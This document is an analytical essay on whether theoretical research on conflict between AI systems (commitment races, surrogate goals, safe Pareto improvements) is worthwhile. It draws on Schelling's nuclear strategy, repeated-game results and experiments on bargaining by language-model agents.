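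This advice also conflicts with Schelling's work on stability. A state that wants stability reassures its opponent that it won't attack, while a state that follows the Berlin paper deliberately makes the situation more dangerous. Gavin argues that both ideas shaped American policy, and that the coercive one helped inspire the gradual bombing of North Vietnam. John McNaughton, who planned much of the bombing, was Schelling's friend and protégé. But Jervis thinks the administration limited the bombing mainly to avoid international condemnation and Chinese intervention. If Gavin is right, part of the concepts' influence was disastrous.

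Schelling also learned things from officials that no theorem would have told him. In September 1961 he ran war games at Camp David about a crisis over Berlin, with Bundy, Kissinger and McNaughton among the players. According to *Some Like it Cold* (Sent 2006), he wrote provocative scenarios but could not get a war started in the games, and neither side would seriously consider using nuclear weapons.

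### The hotline

People often cite the direct link between Moscow and Washington as one of Schelling's successes. Schelling, the State Department official Gerard Smith and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin were among those who suggested it before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The link addressed an older worry about surprise attack. The Soviet Union proposed safeguards against such an attack in 1954, and experts from both sides discussed the subject at Geneva in 1958, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hot Line Agreements*.

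The crisis made the proposal urgent. The United States formally suggested a hotline on December 12, 1962, and the Soviet Union accepted on April 5, 1963, after years of arms talks that had achieved almost nothing. Schelling's ideas made the case for a hotline easy to state, since a leader who can explain a false alarm gives the other side less reason to shoot. But many people could see that without him, and nobody has shown that his version of the argument led the governments to act.

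His theory of bargaining also gives a reason to refuse a hotline, because someone who can't receive messages can't be talked out of a commitment. The two governments wanted one anyway because they had just seen how close they could come to a war neither wanted.

### Theorems for the disarmament agency

Kennedy's administration created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961. A few years later, the agency hired Mathematica, a consulting firm in Princeton, to study the mathematics of negotiation. The firm's team included Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler, Richard Stearns, Gérard Debreu, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, four of whom later won the Nobel prize in economics. Aumann, Maschler and Stearns set out to study gradual disarmament in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, according to its publisher. In gradual disarmament, neither side knows what an agreement would be worth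 to it.

In their basic model, chance selects one of several games, which the players then play repeatedly. One player may know which game it is, while the other has to infer it from the first player's moves. In this example, games A and B are equally likely. The informed player picks a row, the uninformed player picks a column, and the table shows what the uninformed player pays the informed one each round.

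| | Game A, left | Game A, right | Game B, left | Game B, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The informed player can win only on the top row in game A and only on the bottom row in game B. But if it always plays the winning row, after one round its opponent knows which game they are in, and from then on picks the column where the informed player wins nothing. If the informed player ignores what it knows and chooses its row by coin toss every round, it reveals nothing and averages 1/4. Over a long game, it can't guarantee itself more than that. A country that acts on secret knowledge of its own arsenal has the same problem, because its rival watches what it does.

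The informed player sometimes does better by using its secret than by concealing it. Let p be the probability that the uninformed player gives to game A, and let u(p) be what the informed player can secure per round by never using its secret. Aumann and Maschler proved that in the long run the informed player can secure exactly Cav u(p) per round, where Cav u is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. A function is concave if a straight line between two points on its graph never rises above the graph. In the example, u(p) is p(1 − p), which is already concave, so the informed player gains nothing in the long run by using its secret.

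The theorem can be used to work out how much of a secret to reveal. Take a different pair of games, in which u is 1 when p is 25% or 75%, but 0 when p is 0%, 50% or 100%. If the informed player hides everything, p stays at 50% and it gets 0. If it reveals everything, p moves to 0% or 100% and it also gets 0. But if it randomizes its opening move, playing top with probability 3/4 in game A and 1/4 in game B, its opponent's estimate of p moves to 75% or 25%, and the informed player gets 1 per round either way.

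Sorin, a mathematician who reviewed the 1995 book that collected the reports, describes several further results. In a game of n rounds, the informed player can average at most a constant divided by √n more than the long-run figure. When both sides have secrets, the infinitely repeated game may have no value, meaning there is no single payoff that one side can guarantee itself and the other can hold it to. The result closest to disarmament is that two sides whose interests partly coincide may have no equilibrium in which they cooperate, even if both would gain from it, because each lacks information about the other and cheating is possible.

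There is no record of a negotiator using this work. Even specialists had trouble getting hold of it, because the agency's reports were not published at the time. Sorin knew the reports only by their code numbers until a colleague gave him copies of three. He describes their influence on other theorists, who spent decades extending the results. Sergiu Hart proved in 1985 that every equilibrium in one class of these games follows a pattern that Aumann, Maschler and Stearns had found in 1968.

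The work was a great success in economics, a field the disarmament agency wasn't funding. According to the citation for the 1995 Lanchester Prize, quoted in INFORMS's *Michael B. Maschler*, it had "profoundly influenced economic thinking in recent decades". In 2011, about 45 years after the original work, Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow used the same construction to work out what an informed party should disclose to persuade someone. Their paper helped to launch information design, one of the four areas in the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute.

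### Where stability came from

The historian Benjamin Wilson argued in 2019 that Schelling's most important concept, stability, did not come from game theory. Schelling trained in the 1940s as a macroeconomist in the tradition of John Maynard Keynes, and Wilson traces the concept to the models Schelling learned in that training. If Wilson is right, Schelling's career is a weaker precedent for AI conflict theory.

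Wilson's main evidence is the 1958 paper in which Schelling introduced the idea. The paper opens with a game in matrix form, but halfway through Schelling replaces it with a model in which each side keeps adjusting its probability of attacking in response to the other's. Each side in this model takes the other's probability as given and reacts to it, instead of reasoning about what the other will choose, as a player in a game would.

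Suppose, using invented numbers, that each side in a model of this kind has a 2% chance of attacking for reasons of its own and, out of fear, adds half of the chance that the other will attack. Both settle at 4%, because 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4. If a false alarm pushes one side up to 12%, the other rises to 8%, the first falls to 6%, the other falls to 5%, and both drift back toward 4%, so the system is stable. If each side instead adds 90% of the other's chance, they settle at 20%. If each adds 100% or more, they never settle, and the chances keep rising until somebody attacks. Protected weapons reduce the share that each side adds.

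The arithmetic is the Keynesian multiplier. If people spend half of every extra dollar they receive, an extra $2 of investment raises national income by $4. Schelling had published papers in the 1940s that used the same crossed curves and stability condition, and he had published a textbook on national income in 1951. He told Wilson about this training in emails, though he doesn't mention Keynes in his two longest autobiographical pieces after the Nobel prize. In the 1958 paper he also warned that the matrix game's concept of stability was not relevant to the second model.

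Wilson's evidence is strong for this one concept but doesn't cover the others. Schelling resented attempts to deny game theory's role in his work. When the scholar Hedley Bull claimed that Schelling's insights did not need game theory, Schelling complained to Jervis, "How could Hedley know how I arrived at my ideas?" He arrived at commitment, at least, through game theory. But he also told an interviewer that he had learned more about strategic behavior from ancient Greek history and from watching salesmen.

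If Wilson is right, the precedent supports a weaker claim than defenders of AI conflict theory might want: someone who thinks in simple models can produce a concept that officials use, even if the models are not games and the concept does not depend on a theorem. The reception of the 1958 paper is also discouraging. The paper's model implied that both sides should scrap their warning systems to reduce the chance of attacking by mistake. RAND's strategists thought the opposite. They adopted the word "stability" to justify deployments they already favored but did not adopt the recommendation, which is close to what policy researchers call symbolic use.

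### Did any of it guide decisions?

Wilson's account of RAND fits a broader skepticism about the influence of civilian strategists. Bruce Kuklick argued in *Blind Oracles* (2006) that they had little effect on the decisions that mattered, and that officials mostly used their ideas to justify choices they had made on other grounds. The journalist Fred Kaplan had claimed in 1983 that RAND's analysts taught a generation of leaders how to think about the bomb. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because officials can talk in a strategist's language and still decide according to budgets, allies and elections.

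Some game theorists also objected to how Schelling used the theory. Sent reports that Martin Shubik accused him of not adequately understanding or applying its central theorems. The economist Avinash Dixit replied that Schelling showed it was possible to be rigorous "without being overtly mathematical". Anatol Rapoport, reviewing *The Strategy of Conflict*, judged that it helped link game theory with other ideas but did not contribute to game theory itself. If Shubik was right, the theorems deserve even less credit for Schelling's concepts, but the concepts could still be sound.

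Field goes further and denies that game theory offers much guidance about conflict. The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped to found game theory, wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union, and Field thinks he reasoned correctly from the theory's usual assumptions. If two nuclear powers care only about themselves, and a first strike has some chance of destroying the other's weapons or its will to retaliate, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, in which attacking is better whatever the other side does. Neither side attacked in forty years, so Field concludes that people differ from the players the theory describes, and that Schelling's best insights depended on recognizing this.

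Zagare (2018), in *Explaining the Long Peace*, replies that a bad application doesn't discredit a method, any more than a collapsed bridge discredits engineering. He doubts that von Neumann saw the Cold War as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Moving first gives no advantage in that game, so it can't explain why von Neumann was in a hurry. Zagare also argues that rational states can deter each other if the model allows them to retaliate.

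His rankings give each state 4 for winning, 3 for the status quo, 2 for nuclear war and 1 for losing. If A attacks and B can still respond, B will, because it prefers war to losing, so A gets 2. If A waits, B faces the same choice and also does better by waiting, so A gets 3. Neither attacks, though the same preferences produced war in Field's version.

Field and Zagare differ mainly over whether the victim of a first strike can hit back. If it can't, attacking has a payoff of 4 and von Neumann's conclusion follows. If it can and would want to, peace follows. Wohlstetter and Schelling asked the same question about bombers and missiles. The answer depends on how many weapons would survive, which game theory can't determine, though it can show why the number matters so much. The theory is less helpful if a state would rather lose than retaliate, because its threat is then not credible. Schelling's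 remedy, which he proposed for Berlin, was to create a risk that war would start without anyone deciding to start it.

Field and Zagare describe the same lull, despite their differences. Field says that analysts had begun to lose faith in game theory by the end of the 1960s. Zagare says that it almost disappeared from writing on national security for nearly two decades after 1960, because strategists thought Schelling had said everything a game theorist could say about deterrence.

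### What carries over to AI

The nuclear strategists had access to decision-makers that AI conflict theorists lack. Schelling had worked on the Marshall Plan with McNaughton and served in the White House before he wrote about strategy, and a former colleague of his chose the president's weekend reading. The ideas of AI conflict theorists have so far reached expert reports, a government research agenda and, less directly, a group of funders. The people they most need to persuade work at a few AI companies, and in 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk was still planning how to approach them.

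Kennedy also had an urgent problem. He read the Berlin paper while preparing a speech to the nation about the crisis, and after the Cuban missile crisis frightened both governments, the hotline went from formal proposal to acceptance in under four months. No two AI systems are known to have locked in incompatible demands with anything like those stakes, and a developer who reads about commitment races today has no comparably urgent decision to make. The hotline does suggest that an idea can go unused until a crisis and still be adopted then, if enough people already know it.

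Nuclear analysts could also study weapons that already existed. They could count bombers, measure the accuracy of missiles and estimate how many weapons would survive an attack. Nobody can yet make comparable measurements of the commitments of future AI systems. But AI researchers can run experiments more easily. Schelling could run his war games only a few times, with busy officials who knew that it was a game. Researchers can make language models bargain thousands of times and change one condition at a time, though tomorrow's models may behave differently from today's.

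Nuclear weapons already existed, and institutions and strategists already had interests tied to them. The Air Force embraced counterforce when it needed a mission, and strategists welcomed stability when it justified deployments they already wanted. No department's budget depends on surrogate goals or safe Pareto improvements, so people are less likely to distort these ideas, but also less likely to advocate for them.

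Successful concepts from nuclear strategy may well remain vague when applied to AI. Gavin cites the nuclear scholar James Acton's observation that supporters of "strategic stability" have never agreed on a definition. Analysts now apply the term to AI too. Gavin also doubts that the concept was much use to states outside the superpower rivalry, especially where several states competed at once. AI conflict could easily involve more than two parties.

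Jervis suggests that if commitment did become common after 1960, Schelling may have persuaded leaders to use a tactic they would otherwise have avoided, since decision-makers naturally want to keep their options open. Nobody has systematically studied how often they bind themselves instead. This matters for AI because language models learn from text, including what theorists write about the advantages of committing early, so a model could learn how to start a commitment race from a warning about one.

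## Does supplying concepts answer the charge?

Schelling's ideas reached a president without help from theorems, though historians can rarely show that one of them changed a decision. Defenders of AI conflict theory could make a similar case for their own concepts. No author has set it out in full, but pieced together from scattered remarks it needs five premises:

1. AI conflict theory supplied the concepts.
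2. The concepts changed what people concluded about conflict between AI systems.
3. Without the theory, nobody would have reached those conclusions in time to use them.
4. The new conclusions were better than the old ones.
5. The improvement was worth what the research cost.

If all five are true, the theory was worthwhile even though nobody has applied its theorems. But critics complain about the theorems in particular, so it matters whether the credit belongs to the theorems or to the informal essays around them.

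### Would the concepts exist without the theorems?

The four concepts at the center of the dispute began in different places.

| Concept | Who stated it, and when | Form |
|---|---|---|
| **Credible commitment** | Schelling, 1960 | Book with little mathematics |
| **Extortion baseline** | Nozick, 1969 | Philosophy essay |
| **Commitment race** | Kokotajlo, 2019, on a problem he traced to 2009 | Forum post |
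| **Safe Pareto improvement (SPI)** | Oesterheld, 2016, and Baumann, 2017, for surrogate goals; Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021, for the general idea | Unpublished work and a blog post, then a formal paper |

None of these concepts began as a theorem, and credible commitment and the extortion baseline originated outside AI conflict theory. Program equilibrium is the best example of a concept and a theorem introduced together, but Tennenholtz defined and analyzed it in 2004, before the field existed.

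A defender can reply that the formal paper on SPIs went beyond the blog post. Baumann had described one agent changing its own goals to deflect threats. Oesterheld and Conitzer's definition provides a single test for surrogate goals, simulated wars and any other change to how representatives bargain. Some possible cases are much older than the definition. DiGiovanni lists two, single combat between champions and "counting coup", a custom in which Plains Indian warriors won honor by touching an enemy instead of killing him. People could evidently make fighting less destructive without a general definition, but the definition makes it possible to check whether a new proposal is safe.

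Proofs can also correct a concept. In the version of Chicken below, player 1 has slightly more to gain from daring than player 2 does. Sauerberg and Oesterheld let the players write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper, then choose their real actions based on the slips and pay each other.

| Slips | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Both dare** | −9, −9 | −6, −9 |
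| **Only player 1 dares** | 6, 1 | 6, 1 |
| **Only player 2 dares** | 1, 5 | 2, 5 |
| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | 3.6, 3 |

For example, if only player 2's slip reads "dare", it is player 1 who actually dares. The payoffs then total 7 instead of 6, and player 1 hands over 4 of its 6 points.

Player 1 gains in three of the four rows, and player 2 gains in none. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that no agreement of this kind that preserves the players' incentives can do better for either player in any row. The row where only player 1 dares already has the largest possible total, 7, so it can't be improved, and player 2's payoff there has to stay at 1. Because 1 lies between player 2's other payoffs, a rescaling that keeps it fixed while raising the payoffs on one side of it would lower those on the other, so none of player 2's payoffs can change.

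DiGiovanni's agenda introduces SPIs as changes that "make all parties better off". The formal definition requires only that nobody ends up worse off, so a negotiator who knew only the informal description might not expect player 2 to ask for a fee.

Informal arguments, alternating with proofs, have also made the concept more accurate. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann pointed out that neither side may know exactly how attractive the substitute threat is compared with the original. Oesterheld later objected, against his own theory, that players might prefer some third option to both the default and an SPI. DiGiovanni and colleagues responded with a definition that covers any programs the players might have used, instead of singling out one default. Finnveden then found the flaw in their fallback offer.

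Sauerberg and Oesterheld have also tried to measure what the formal methods add. They generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player and searched every game for the best SPI that each method allowed. In the crudest method, which people could think of without any theory, the players agree on one deal that is at least as good for both as anything that might otherwise have happened. The new methods, especially slips of paper with payments, allowed improvements much more often. But payments also tended to make it harder to agree on which SPI to use, since they let the players shift gains from one to the other.

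These results depend on assumptions about how representatives play. When the researchers assumed that representatives also avoid any action that a random mixture of other actions would always beat, SPIs became 11% to 53% more common, depending on the method. Random games may also have little in common with the conflicts people worry about.

Whether the theory supplied the concepts depends on what counts as the theory. If blog and forum posts count, it supplied the commitment race and the SPI. But then much of the credit goes to essays, and a critic who objects only to the theorems could accept that.

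### Would people or AIs have found them anyway?

The theory made less difference if others would soon have had the same ideas. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), Yudkowsky considered something like surrogate goals independently. Kokotajlo named three people who had already described part of the commitment-race problem. But these people read one another's work and worried about the same things. Their independent discoveries suggest that people in that circle could have found the ideas, but don't show that engineers at an AI company would have.

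AIs might also find the ideas on their own. DiGiovanni's agenda concedes that AIs advanced enough to cause a catastrophe will likely use SPIs by default. It justifies further work because early AIs, or the people supervising them, might still mistakenly rule SPIs out, by making crude commitments that are incompatible with an SPI or by removing the other side's reason to join one. Another reason, which Oesterheld and Sauerberg suggested, is that AIs might adopt SPIs too late, after a conflict has started.

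Here is the argument with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AIs able to make binding commitments will come to the brink of a catastrophic war, that an earlier mistake would rule out an SPI in 10% of those cases, and that research would prevent one in ten of those mistakes. The research then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. If the catastrophe were comparable to human extinction, that would be an excellent return on a few salaries. If research prevented only one mistake in a thousand, the chance would be 1 in 200,000.

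DiGiovanni doesn't estimate any of these quantities and says only that default use is "arguably not overwhelmingly likely". High stakes can make almost any safety project look worthwhile, so the useful comparison is with other work the same people could do. When a commenter objected that powerful AIs would work these things out themselves, DiGiovanni replied that the agenda assumed its readers already shared CLR's general priorities and was not meant to be compelling on its own.

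Capable AIs might not get this right without help. DiGiovanni has argued elsewhere that skill at solving problems alone, or at cooperating toward a shared goal, may not carry over to commitment races. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed a solution, but its author found a possibly fatal flaw in it within days, which illustrates how tricky these races are. But one person's trouble with a problem is weak evidence that an AI able to think about it for far longer would also struggle.

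The risk of early mistakes is a clearer reason to spread the concept than to prove theorems. DiGiovanni acknowledges that most of the risk might come from mistakes that people could prevent just by making AIs and their supervisors more aware of SPIs. One intervention under consideration is for AI companies to include good explanations of SPIs in their training data.

However, the concepts alone can lead to conflicting advice. A developer who has read about commitment races will want to put off binding commitments. But surrogate goals may work only if an AI adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments, so a developer who waits could lose the option. Which advice is right depends partly on unsettled questions in the theory, such as whether agents must make the same demands they would make if they knew the other side would refuse the SPI. A more precise answer to these questions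 could change what a developer should do, which is the best argument for continuing the formal work.

Not everyone who understands the problem thinks such results are within reach. Vojta Kovařík, a game theorist who wrote a formal critique of surrogate goals in 2021, wrote in a comment on the agenda that he had thought about SPIs a lot but had always prioritized other research because he "didn't find good enough ways to make progress". He suggested that CLR list example scenarios in which SPIs would help if most of the agenda's questions had been answered. DiGiovanni agreed that concrete scenarios were important but wasn't sure what Kovařík had in mind.

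Kovařík's decision counts against the value of further theoretical work more than against the concept. A concept can be worth knowing even when an expert sees no promising way to develop it. But his request for such scenarios also bears on the concept, because without them it is hard to judge how often the concept would matter.

### What would count against the defense?

A defender can claim of any unused theorem that it shaped how people think, so the claim means little unless some observation could show that it is false.

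An author may cite a concept but would have reached the same conclusion without it. To test for this, a reader can remove the concept and check whether the recommendations still follow. Dozens of later forum posts and comments link to Kokotajlo's post, but a link doesn't show whether the post made a difference. Hammond and colleagues' report does poorly on this test, since older fears of automated nuclear launches are enough to support its advice to keep humans involved in high-stakes decisions.

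The defense would also be hard to maintain if people who knew the concepts made the same mistakes as people who didn't. Researchers could study this with language models, and CLR already plans to check whether models bargain better after reading about SPIs. An experiment could compare three groups of models, one given no explanation of the concept, one given a plain explanation, and one given the theorems as well. If the second group did no better than the first, the concept would have failed the test, at least for those models. If the third did no better than the second, the theorems would have added nothing that current models can use.

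A defender should also be able to name a decision that one of the concepts changed. The clearest case so far comes from the theory's own researchers. Oesterheld and colleagues gave language-model agents the surrogate goal of preventing money from being burned. In their example, a rival demands that Bob withdraw from a local market and threatens to spend $100 on negative ads about his business. Once Bob's agent has the surrogate goal, the rival can threaten to burn $100 instead.

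An engineer who had never heard of surrogate goals would probably tell the agent to ignore this threat, because burning the rival's money doesn't harm Bob. But then the rival would go back to threatening to run the ads. The concept of surrogate goals explains why the agent has to give in to both threats equally often.

The researchers tested four methods on 101 scenarios, each pairing an ordinary threat with a surrogate threat that would cost the threatener the same amount. Explaining the idea in a prompt worked much less well than training the model on examples or using a three-step procedure. In that procedure, the model first decides whether a text contains a surrogate threat. If it does, the model translates the threat into an ordinary one, then responds to the translation in a fresh context that needs no mention of surrogate goals. The researchers separated the steps partly because a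 model that knows a threat is harmless may be less inclined to give in. The three-step procedure also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behavior.

These methods all implement Baumann's 2017 requirement that a surrogate goal make threats neither more nor less attractive, and none of them relies on a theorem. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a concept can change what engineers build, but these engineers already worked on the theory.

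The defense also needs a time limit, because until AI systems make serious commitments to one another, a defender can always say the concepts will matter later. If companies begin to write rules for what their agents may commit to, and those rules neither use the concepts nor avoid the mistakes the concepts describe, that would be good evidence that the concepts had not shaped the decisions they were meant for.

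### How the concepts can mislead

Influential ideas are beneficial only if they are sound. In the 2026 post on "equilibrium", DiGiovanni argues that several common ways of thinking about AI bargaining are confused, including the assumption that agents will play a Nash equilibrium.

In the game of 40 and 60, an analyst who assumes equilibrium will predict a fight at most one time in nine, the rate in the mixed equilibrium. But if each party is confident that the other will demand 40, both demand 60 and are certain to fight. The analyst's assumption excludes this case, because in equilibrium neither party is mistaken about the other.

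Game theorists make that assumption partly because rational players may learn what to expect from one another. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer published a formal result along these lines in 1993. DiGiovanni replies that a party's past choices reflect beliefs about others that it has probably revised since, so it is unclear how to extrapolate from those choices to a new situation. Parties in a commitment race also have a reason not to learn what to expect from one another.

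A player might instead predict the other's choice by imagining itself in the other's position. The economist David Pearce objected in 1984 that this assumes there is only one rational choice. DiGiovanni suggests that rational agents may fall into several clusters, whose members can predict one another but not outsiders.

A more refined concept, Bayesian Nash equilibrium, lets players be uncertain about one another's private information. But it still assumes they know how each player's choices depend on that information. AI bargainers would be uncertain about which programs the others had chosen.

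DiGiovanni prefers to model each agent as making an individual decision under uncertainty, including uncertainty about what the other agents will choose. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed this in 1996, comparing other agents' acts to natural disasters. But the model predicts very little without assumptions about the agents' beliefs. In the game of 40 and 60, demanding either amount is reasonable for some value of p, so any of the four outcomes could occur. DiGiovanni admits that working out which beliefs are plausible is hard, but thinks it is better than choosing equilibrium for mathematical convenience.

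The objection doesn't refute the theorems about equilibria. Tennenholtz's theorem still shows which outcomes programs could sustain if the players expected them, but it is a mistake to treat it as a forecast. This mistake is a particular danger for the defense, because people who learn the concept without the theorem are less likely to notice what it assumes.

"Bargaining power" can mislead in a similar way. DiGiovanni finds the term useful as shorthand, but warns that people who take it too literally may conclude that anything that makes conflict less harmful must reduce somebody's bargaining power, and so reject SPIs in advance. SPIs can reduce the damage from a clash while each side keeps its original demand. DiGiovanni also uses the term, writing in the agenda that some SPIs "preserve" bargaining power, but explains what that means and sets aside the separate problem that parties may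 demand more because they expect an SPI.

The language of races can lead to another mistake. Suppose Alice offers to take part in an SPI, and Bob has avoided learning anything about her commitments. Someone who thinks of Bob as trying to "move first" might advise him to ignore every such offer, since responding to one would mean moving second. DiGiovanni points out that this doesn't follow, because learning of Alice's demand could hurt Bob, but it isn't clear why learning of her offer would. DiGiovanni finds the idea of a commitment race helpful in some contexts but is wary of the term's associations. For instance, "race" suggests speed, although clock time isn't what matters.

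Warnings about commitment races might even encourage them. In the game of 40 and 60, a party that sees a 20% chance of the other demanding 60 will demand 60 itself. If reading about races raises its estimate to 40%, it will demand the safer 40 instead. But if it learns from the same text that opponents give way to whoever commits first, it might lower its estimate and hurry to commit to 60.

There is very little evidence on which effect is stronger. Kokotajlo reports that when he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless, and that he was later glad he couldn't actually commit himself. That is one person's recollection about a related idea. An experimenter could give some language models an essay on commitment races and others an unrelated text, then compare how quickly each group makes binding demands. Until somebody runs such a comparison, the worry is plausible but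 unproven. The worry also applies more strongly to AIs than to people, because an AI might be able to make the commitment that Kokotajlo could not.

### What the concepts cost

Few people do this work. When it announced its online course in 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk estimated that about 2.5 full-time-equivalent people were working on SPIs. *Theory for aligning multiple AIs*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, puts the wider field at about 10. Only two of the eleven outputs it lists are papers on program equilibrium or SPIs, and several others are experiments on language models. Assuming each person costs $200,000 a year, SPI research costs about $500,000 a year and the wider field about $2 million.

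Inventing a concept can take little effort. Kokotajlo's post is a few pages long, and he described its claims as vaguely stated. But the effort behind it also includes years of earlier discussion, which nobody has tried to measure.

Teaching a concept takes more work in total, because every new person has to learn it. CLR's course took each participant five to seven hours a week for four weeks, or 20 to 28 hours. It required basic game theory but not very advanced mathematics, and the hardest readings were parts of Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper and the paper by DiGiovanni and colleagues. The course prepares people to do research, so an engineer who only needs to recognize an SPI could presumably learn enough in much less time.

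Proving theorems takes longest. Five years passed between Oesterheld's idea and the formal paper, and another three before DiGiovanni and colleagues circulated their theorem on when players would join an SPI. If 2.5 people each work 2,000 hours a year, their total is 5,000 hours, as many as 180 to 250 people would spend on the course. This gives anyone who thinks lack of awareness is the main obstacle a reason to spend more on teaching. The comparison is rough, since the 2.5 people do more than prove theorems and the course depends on their research.

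Proving theorems may be getting easier relative to developing concepts. Duclaux and colleagues left some of their proofs to an AI agent and checked the results by computer. DiGiovanni wants to hand more SPI research to AIs, including formalizing and proving results. Conceptual work is harder to delegate, because current models are mostly poor at it and people can't check the results quickly. If proofs become easy to produce before good concepts do, the effort theorems take will be a weaker objection to proving them, and researchers will need to spend more of their time deciding which assumptions are worth making.

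So few people do this research that it doesn't have to achieve much to be worth the money. The work they would otherwise have done matters more. Kovařík chose other work, and the commenter who doubted the agenda wished its researchers would do something more recognizably likely to have an impact, because so few people work on conceptual problems in alignment.

### The version that survives

The broad defense, that the theorems were worthwhile for supplying concepts, fails because the concepts did not come from the theorems. Credible commitment and the extortion baseline came from elsewhere, and the commitment race needed no theorem. Crediting the informal work instead makes a stronger defense, but a defender still has to find people outside the field who reached a different conclusion because of that work.

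It is easier to defend the narrower claim that a small, inexpensive group of researchers described two things AI developers may need to know: binding commitments can cause conflict, and agents can sometimes make a clash less harmful without changing their demands. For SPIs, the proofs also exposed conditions that the informal idea had missed or left vague. Some theorems are therefore useful even if nobody applies them directly, because they keep people from misapplying the concept. This doesn't justify every theorem. For example, the result that finding an SPI is NP-complete changes little about what a developer should do.

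On this version, a question is worth settling with a proof when the answer would change the advice that goes with the concept. One such question, still open in the theory, is whether to adopt a surrogate goal before making other commitments.
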